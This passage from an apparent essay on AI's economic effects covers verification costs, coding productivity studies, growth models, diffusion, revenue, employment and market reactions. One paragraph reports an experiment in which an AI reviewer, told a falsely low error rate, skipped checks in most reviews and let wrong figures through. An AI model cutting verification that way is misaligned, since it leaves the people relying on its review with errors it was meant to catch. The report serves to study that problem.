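Checking isn't all or nothing, and Lijo works out how much of it a firm should buy. In his model, a checker who spends *V* minutes on a defective draft finds the defect with probability

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect. In his example κ is 5 minutes, repairing a defect takes 10 minutes, and dealing with one that escapes takes 600. Checking then stops paying when the AI's error rate falls below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

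Above that rate, a better model saves checking time but doesn't improve the finished work. If the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a sensible checker spends about 11.5 minutes less on each draft and still lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts. Quality improves only when the model becomes good enough to use unchecked. To be 95% confident that it is, the firm would need about 352 audited drafts in a row without an error. These exact results depend on the assumed detection curve. A more robust result is that someone who trusts the AI too much checks less and lets more errors through.

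Lijo had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was one model following costs that he had written into its prompt, so the result doesn't establish how people behave. But it does show why measuring only time is misleading, since the reviews that skipped the lookups would have counted as a productivity gain.

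The effort needed to check an expert's work varies a great deal between occupations. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats verifiability as a property of the task. For example, a client can accept a mathematical proof from a system it doesn't trust if software can check the proof. There is no such test for a lawyer's advice on an ambiguous contract, and a mistake may surface only years later in court.

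Low-skilled work can also have a high threshold, because some mistakes can't be undone. In Epoch AI's trial of copying an article into publishing software, the agent's cursor at one point hovered over the button that would have emailed the piece, errors included, to more than ten thousand subscribers. By contrast, a system that succeeds at a quarter of its attempts at one kind of task may still be worth using where failures are easy to spot, even though it is nowhere near an AGI.

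### Very large tasks with cheap checks

If verification matters this much, AI should be most useful on software that is easy to test, even when the job is very large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from early 2026, describes a trial of this on two software projects, each of which would take 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders, AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

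The agents built a set of tests and then kept changing the program to pass more of them. A bad decision on such a project usually means another round of repairs, whereas on other work it might go unnoticed and spoil the result. Easy checking also helps AI companies train their models, because they can score practice attempts automatically. *V* and *p* are not independent, because AI tends to succeed more often on tasks that are easy to check.

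Redwood Research estimates that the 50% time horizon on such tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, though the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter. The agents' code was low quality. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. These are one researcher's estimates, and nobody else can check them because the essay doesn't identify the tasks.

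MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, offers firmer evidence. Models must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an unaided engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour, even two weeks of the engineer's time would cost $8,000. If checking the result were free, trying the model first would be worthwhile even with about a 3% chance of success.

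Checking cost almost nothing here because the original program defines the right output. A firm that wanted a new program would have to define that output itself. Models may also have seen the original code in training, although they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.7 scored 56%, the best result The Decoder reported, and every model failed on the most complex programs. A single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, so *A* isn't always negligible.

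### When human review becomes the bottleneck

Most programming is done in organisations where colleagues review each other's changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged.

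The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, an increase of 109%. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

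Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, reached $856 per developer per month, or roughly $19 per pull request. Review was a harder constraint than cost. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

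The company was in effect cutting *V* and accepting a greater risk of missed errors. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals are a crude measure, because a defect can go unnoticed for years. AI-written code may also need more checking than a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code.

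Other companies should probably expect smaller gains. This company supplied AI tools without token limits and encouraged experiments, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50% and the number of software releases by 30%.

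They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, so neither is a good replacement for the other. If both had equal weight at some stage, doubling the incoming code without adding human effort would raise output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. So a firm that delegates coding and changes nothing else will soon be paying for code that sits waiting for human work at later stages.

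Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, which can be valuable with only a few dozen users.

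### Time saved and value gained

Neither of these studies assigned AI tools at random. METR did in early 2025, when it let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on some of their tasks and forbade it on others. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%) and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The tools are now long out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

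The average slowdown doesn't show which tasks were worth delegating. Each task was done only with AI or only without it, and Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. A firm that used AI only where it helped might have saved time, even though developers lost time on average.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures probably a lower bound on the gain and only weak evidence of its size. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The trial therefore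 missed many of the tasks on which delegating to AI would have saved the most time.

Other methods avoid that problem but tend to err in the opposite direction. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an engineer without AI. The implied time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

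One reason for the gap is that AI changes which tasks people do. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. The survey relied on self-reports from a convenience sample, so the difference between the two answers is more informative than either number.

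The delegation rule needs a small change for tasks like the dashboard. If the expert's version costs $400 but the result is worth only $120, the firm would never have commissioned it, so a successful AI attempt is worth only $120. With a $10 attempt, a $75 check and no redoing after a failure, the expected gain is 120*p* − 85, which is positive only if *p* is above 71%. A firm that applied the original 21% threshold would produce more and lose money on much of it. Counts of commits, pull requests and releases don't measure these losses, because they rise whether or not the extra work was worth its cost.

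Nearly all this evidence also comes from software, where AI is most advanced and testing is unusually easy. The few results from other fields vary. The consultants became faster and less accurate, while physicians in a trial that Lijo cites took about two minutes longer per case with AI and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. A hospital might gladly accept the extra two minutes for better reasoning, but it would reject the tool if it counted only the time saved.

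## How automated tasks add up to growth, jobs and revenue

Economists estimate AI's effect on a whole economy by adding up the savings from automating individual tasks, and their estimates differ widely. Some expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Others have built models in which the world economy grows by more than 20% a year. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI takes over, how fast that happens and how much the remaining tasks limit growth.

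### Acemoglu's calculation

The simplest method multiplies two numbers:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

Cutting the cost of a task raises total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, in proportion to the task's share of GDP. If AI cuts costs by 20% on tasks that make up a tenth of GDP, productivity rises by about 2%. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem and is accurate only for small changes.

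Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule to recent AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first circulated the calculation in 2024. He began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and another that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which left 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving, he averaged two experiments with early AI tools, one on writing (a gain of about 40%) and one on customer support (about 14%), and got 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving was 14.4%. The answer was therefore

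$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.66% over ten years.

The inputs are outdated. Both experiments used tools from before AI agents could work for hours on their own, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. The first row of the table below shows Acemoglu's calculation. The other rows use larger inputs, chosen only to illustrate how the result changes.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
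|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 2.7% |

Published estimates cover much of this range. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about the same as the second row. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists a forecast of 15% over roughly ten years, as in the third row. So economists can agree on the formula and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of twenty. But even in the last row, where AI cuts the cost of half of all tasks by 60%, the result is far short of 20% a year.

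*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the calculation leaves out the most important channels, especially research. If more scientific fields could advance by using more computing power, productivity growth might double. This seems a fair objection to treating 0.66% as a forecast of AI's whole effect, because making a task cheaper raises output once, whereas faster research can keep raising it every year.

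### The tasks that remain

Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of work, in steps that all have to be done, and AI makes 80 of those hours instant and free. The other 20 hours still take people 20 hours, so the same staff can make at most five times as much. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes instant, output can rise to at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times its old level. Automating 80% of the work gives a factor of 5, and automating 99% gives a factor of 100. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces this kind of limit to Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about how much faster a computer program can run if only part of it can be split between processors.

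When *f* is small, the limit is almost the same as Acemoglu's formula. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of all software becoming free. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy, so the limit is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. This ignores any new uses people would find for free software, but it shows why spectacular progress in one industry can have a small effect on the whole economy.

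The limit rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the steps are needed in fixed proportions, so extra output from one can't make up for a shortage of another. It also assumes that customers want the extra output, that materials and equipment keep up, and that the people whose work AI takes over can do the remaining steps. If a hospital automates its paperwork but its clerks can't perform surgery, it will save money on clerks without treating more patients.

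The limit also applies to the level of output, not its growth rate. If automating 80% of the economy's work took 30 years and raised output by the full factor of 5, output would grow by about 5.5% a year. If it took 10 years, output would grow by about 17% a year. In both cases the extra growth would end unless AI took over more tasks. Models of full automation, however, can produce explosive growth because no human step remains to limit output. Machines could do all the work of making more machines, and the added output could be used to build still more.

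The last few tasks matter most in this calculation. Going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the limit on output, from 50 to 100 times its present level, while going from 0% to 1% raises it by only about 1%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last task will be checking the machines' work, and that human oversight would prevent a growth explosion even if it were only 1% of all tasks. That may be right, but output could still grow up to 100-fold, so bottlenecks are a much better argument against infinite growth than against very large growth.

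Jones and Tonetti looked for evidence of such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, in American economic history. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at their actual rate. Most of the benefit therefore came from using machines for new tasks rather than improving them at tasks they already did. This suggests that when an AI system first becomes competent at a task, the economic effect may be larger than that of its later progress from good to superhuman. The evidence is shaky, though, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. They call this a "heroic measurement" and describe the paper's numbers as preliminary.

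In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

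### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the best-known model that projects much faster growth. It simulates how investment in chips and research makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and part of the extra output funds more investment. During automation, simulated growth is 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3% a year.

In the model, surprisingly little automation is enough for very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. In a version with less investment and with workers who never change tasks, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

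*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the divergence between the two camps largely to weak links. But GATE has weak links too. It treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of more of the others. Unlike the fixed-proportions calculation, it lets an abundance of one task partly make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for fixed proportions and about 0.6 in GATE's default settings.

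That modest-looking difference has a huge effect. *GATE* combines tasks with a formula from which one can work out the limit when AI supplies unlimited amounts of 80% of them:

| Elasticity of substitution | Limit if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | Limit if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 5 times | No gain |
| 0.25 | 8.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 (GATE's default) | 59 times | 12 times |

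The middle row uses the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for the stages of software production, which may not apply to the whole economy. The table's figures are also limits on total work done, which is only one input to production. If work rose 59-fold while buildings and equipment stayed the same, and a 1% increase in work raised output by 0.6%, output would rise about 12-fold.

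The bottom-right figure is a reason to be cautious, because it implies that the economy could do 12 times as much useful work even if nobody doing the remaining tasks did more than before. Economists estimate elasticities from much smaller changes, and nobody knows whether the estimates still apply when the output of some tasks becomes almost unlimited. Potlogea and Ho did find that much tighter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration. In GATE, though, AI can eventually do every task with enough computing power, so the bottlenecks are always temporary.

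GATE's other assumptions bias its growth estimates in both directions. The model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes the estimates too low. It makes them too high by assuming that software can replace all human labour, including physical work that would need robots, and that a task is automated as soon as AI can do it at a reasonable cost. Its default settings gave 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They also gave an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI recommends using the model to understand the main forces at work rather than to predict numbers, which seems wise given the 2027 figure.

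So the dispute is mostly about speed. Speed also matters in a model by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), where growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The pace of automation depends partly on AI research and partly on how quickly firms adopt new capabilities, which GATE doesn't model explicitly.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion

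*AGI is not a milestone* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) argues that putting new capabilities to use will take decades. It concludes that if a company announces it has built AGI, nobody else has a reason to act differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first bomb had clearly worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They argue that people would disagree about whether AGI had arrived, and that its economic effects would have to wait until companies had built products around it, trained their staff, reorganised their work and persuaded regulators to allow it. They expect diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy after it first works, to happen at human speed because it depends on people and institutions.

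They also criticise OpenAI's charter for defining AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In their view, no laboratory test could establish this, because it depends on conditions in the world and not only on what the AI can do. For example, an AI can't outperform a medical researcher if society won't let it run experiments on patients, however much it knows about medicine. People will also move to tasks that AI hasn't taken over, so which work is economically valuable will keep changing.

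Electricity is one precedent for a delay between the arrival of a technology and its big gains. The economic historian Paul David explained this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

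The delay should be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because an office worker can try a new model on the day it comes out, and AI systems can write some of the software that connects them to a firm's records. But this mainly speeds up the technical part of the job. A hospital still has to decide who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and a software company still needs people to review code. Narayanan and Kapoor probably go too far when they say there's "no reason" to expect rapid effects in future, but they make a much stronger case that capability alone won't produce those effects.

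"AGI is not a milestone" claims in its subtitle that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. That seems to include thresholds short of AGI, and the claim largely holds for forecasts of national productivity. Someone who learns that AI can now do a week's worth of programming still doesn't know when GDP will respond.

The argument is much weaker when one organisation can act alone. A firm that finds an AI system good enough at a task can start using it without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor advise firms to adopt AI cautiously and run careful experiments, and a firm can use a capability threshold to decide when an experiment is worth running. A declaration of AGI would be a poor guide for that decision because it doesn't identify the task.

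Weak links affect harm differently from growth. Jones observes that breaking a single link in a chain can do great damage. A system that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP but still help someone attack the financial system. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies and regulators can limit the power they give to AI systems, however capable the systems are. Such limits are sensible for firms that want to behave well, but an attacker has no reason to adopt them.

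They also concede that some effects might be sudden if AI systems could improve themselves without limit, so they want early warning systems for that. Such a warning is itself a capability threshold. They add that a system could count as AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI, which is another reason to watch for self-improvement specifically.

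### Revenue, adoption and profits

AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its CFO (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who said it was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters cited a single source who said Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). These figures are all unaudited, and a company can reach a high annualised rate without sustaining it for a year.

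Firms are adopting AI more slowly than that growth might suggest. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). The survey counts a firm where one person drafts letters with AI the same as one that has reorganised its whole business around it, so it is a better measure of how many firms use AI than of how much they rely on it.

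Still, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, AI adoption has reached 22%, which is fast compared with electricity. The forecast of a 15% productivity gain assumes, based on past technologies, that a boom begins about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted it. If AI adoption kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in under five years. That is a crude extrapolation, and firms may take much longer to reorganise around AI than to adopt it.

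Larger companies are further ahead with AI, but their profits don't yet show much change. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The survey depends on what respondents know and choose to report, and the 37% figure doesn't measure the size of the effects.

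Profits can also stay flat even when AI is useful. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to lower prices, so customers get the benefit. A firm may also spend money on retraining and new software for several years before the savings exceed the cost. But some firms are surely paying for AI that doesn't help them, and the survey doesn't show which ones.

### Why the national figures barely move

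If the latest reports are accurate, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $135 billion a year in revenue. That would be less than half a percent of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion a year, even if both companies made all their sales in America. Revenue that starts from a small base can triple in a year and still be hard to detect in GDP.

AI companies' sales to other firms don't add directly to GDP, because GDP counts only final goods and services. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI, that spending is a cost of producing legal advice. GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better advice, or frees people and money to produce something else. If the firm pays OpenAI instead of another supplier, OpenAI's revenue rises, but total output may not.

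Buyers may gain more than they pay. If every dollar of the $135 billion saved three dollars of other costs, the net saving would be $270 billion, or about 0.9% of US GDP. That would be a large benefit, but it would have built up over several years, and productivity growth often varies by as much from one year to the next. Economists would therefore struggle to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

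Bottlenecks inside firms may keep much of the saving from automated tasks from reaching the wider economy. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote by far more than the number of programs they released. The AI company earns money when the developer uses the tool, whether or not a customer uses the result. Revenue is therefore good evidence that people want AI, but it doesn't measure what the economy gains from it.

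### Young workers

Employment effects may show up in particular groups before they show up in the national total. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare young workers in occupations that AI could greatly affect, such as software development and customer service, with those in less exposed ones. Their latest update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

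We would expect this pattern from the bottleneck argument if AI takes over junior tasks first. The remaining tasks become more valuable, which is good for people who can already do them. But recent graduates may not have the experience for those tasks, and the junior work that used to provide it is disappearing. GATE's two assumptions about displaced workers, that they all change tasks easily or that none of them do, could each be right for a different age group.

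Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Hiring in exposed occupations weakened from 2022, when interest rates rose and technology companies stopped the rapid recruitment of the pandemic years. The Stanford researchers tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for the firm affects both groups. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a firm short of money might cut junior programmers before junior sales staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

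The gap also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If 100 young people worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and 10 moved from the first group to the second, employment would be 90 in exposed jobs and 110 in other jobs. That is a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. The real groups aren't equal in size, but some of the 19% could reflect this kind of movement.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This is stronger evidence of AI's effect on those workers, because the researchers knew who was using it. But the data predate today's agents, and an average over people who already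 have jobs could miss a fall in the hiring of new graduates. A study that linked each firm's use of AI agents to the number of graduates it hired would test the Stanford result better than another comparison of occupations.

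## How financial markets respond to AI capability

Productivity and employment statistics record AI's effects after they happen. Share and bond prices can move years earlier, because investors pay today for what they expect later. Investors also lose money when they're wrong, so they have more reason to be careful than most people who answer surveys about AI.

News that an AI system does one kind of work well can move share prices across a whole industry, even if nobody has changed their mind about AGI, because each share is a claim on one company's profits. A long-term government bond pays a fixed amount, and its price depends on how much people will want that money in the future compared with now, so AI affects it mainly by changing what investors expect to happen to the whole economy.

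### Share prices and narrow capabilities

If investors expect a company's profits to grow at a steady rate forever, a simple formula gives its value:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{next year's profit}}{\text{required return} - \text{growth rate}}$$

A software company that will earn $100 million next year, with 5% growth and a required return of 10%, is worth $2 billion. If a new AI tool persuades investors that growth will be only 3%, the company's value falls 29% to $1.43 billion, although it hasn't lost any customers. Companies with high expected growth are the most sensitive because their value is next year's earnings divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate, and that gap is already small.

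The largest one-day market reaction to an AI model came on 27 January 2025. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware could download and run. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, and DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The Nasdaq Composite index fell about 3%. Constellation and Vistra, two power companies that hoped to supply data centres, fell by a larger percentage than Nvidia, while Apple rose.

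R1 was no better than the best American models, so the news was its cost. Investors seem to have concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips and less electricity, which fits the pattern of share price gains and losses. But that conclusion was weakly supported, because DeepSeek's cost figure left out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of hardware, and because cheaper AI can increase use so much that total demand for chips rises. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day.

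DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December and released R1 on 20 January, but Nvidia's share price fell sharply only after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Either investors needed a week to understand the news, or many of them were reacting to the sudden attention DeepSeek was getting.

A year later, the losses fell on companies that sell software and information. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, including one that reviewed contracts. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16%. Its European rivals RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell 14% and 13%. Bloomberg put the day's losses in software, financial services and asset management at about $285 billion.

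The plugins were mostly written instructions and connections to other software, built around a model that customers could already use. Investors were therefore reacting less to a new capability than to the prospect that Anthropic would compete directly for software firms' customers. Other things were also pushing prices down. Software shares had been falling for weeks, and Microsoft had lost 10% on 29 January after its results made investors worry about its cloud growth and heavy spending. Some of the selling may also have been a mistake, because a plugin that reviews contracts doesn't replace a database of case law.

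People remember these episodes because prices moved, which makes them a biased sample. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around those dates, the S&P 500 and Nvidia moved about as much as they did around randomly chosen ones, apart from brief exceptions early in the period examined. This doesn't rule out large effects on particular companies, since a release may help one firm and hurt another. Anyone testing whether a capability threshold matters to an industry should name the exposed companies in advance and compare them with similar unexposed ones, because picking the day's biggest losers afterwards proves very little.

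### What low interest rates imply

Government bonds are better suited to questions about the whole economy. Economists often relate the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, to expected growth:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here ρ is time preference (how strongly people prefer to have things sooner), θ is their aversion to uneven consumption, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. People who expect to be much richer in ten years want to enjoy some of that wealth now. They borrow more and save less, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

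If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone became certain that growth would be 20%, the rate would rise to 21%. A 1% annual risk of a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to collect the money would also raise the rate, by about one percentage point, because it works like extra impatience.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in an essay they first posted in January 2023. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high, whether the AI was going to make everyone rich or kill everyone. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

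Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5% when the essay appeared and 2.5% in 2025. Both figures are far below 21%, so investors aren't certain of an imminent boom, but they might still think one fairly likely. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, and an extra dollar is worth very little in a future where everyone is rich, so the price depends mostly on the futures in which nothing dramatic happens.

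The table below illustrates this with the same values of ρ and θ. It assumes growth is 2% for ten years and then either stays at 2% or jumps to 20% for the next twenty.

| Probability of a boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

Even a one-in-four chance of explosive growth adds only 0.9 percentage points to yields, about as much as they rose between early 2023 and 2025. Government borrowing and central bank policy can easily cause a change of that size. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against confident forecasts of a boom, but they can't show whether investors put the chance of transformative AI at 5% or 20%.

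The formula is also open to doubt. It predicts a no-AI rate of 5% if θ is 2, a common choice, but actual rates have usually been much lower. One reason for the gap is that the formula leaves out uncertainty. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. Investors may also give some weight to a long stagnation, which would partly cancel the effect of a possible boom.

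Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth AI produces. If AI produced ten times as many of today's goods, people would soon have little use for an extra dollar. If it instead produced new goods, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, a dollar might be more valuable in the future than it is now. People would then save for the treatment, and interest rates could fall even as the economy grew rapidly.

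The catastrophe half of the argument depends on how people behave when they think extinction is likely. They might stop saving for retirement, or they might reason that their savings matter only if humanity survives, and plan for that case. Very few people have faced this choice, so there is little evidence about which they would do.

Markets probably correct errors about next year's profits much better than errors about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth or human extinction. The potential reward for correcting the second kind of error is large. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years rose from 2.5% to 5.5%, its price would fall by nearly 60%, and an investor who had bet against it would profit. But that investor has to keep paying for the bet until other people agree. If they agree only once explosive growth has happened, the winnings will be worth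 little, and after an extinction they will be worth nothing.

Evidence from ordinary times gives the formula some support. Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and colleagues found higher medium-term real rates in countries where people expected faster growth and where growth later was faster. Earlier studies, which used short-term rates or cruder measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. None of these countries expected 20% growth, so the comparison doesn't directly test the extreme case.

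Other models produce very different results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour the household will control. Competition for that wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. A year later, Maresca published a model in which progress towards AGI lowers interest rates, so theory alone doesn't settle even the direction of the effect.

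### Bond yields around model releases

Event studies measure how interest rates change when news arrives, so they don't require an estimate of what rates should be. If a better model convinces investors that faster growth is coming, the formula predicts that yields will rise. Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields instead fell in the weeks around the 30 releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower 30 trading days afterward. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

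Thirty events is a small sample, and plenty of other news moved bonds in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. In a second test, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. They also split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for a general AI system earlier or later. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

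| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
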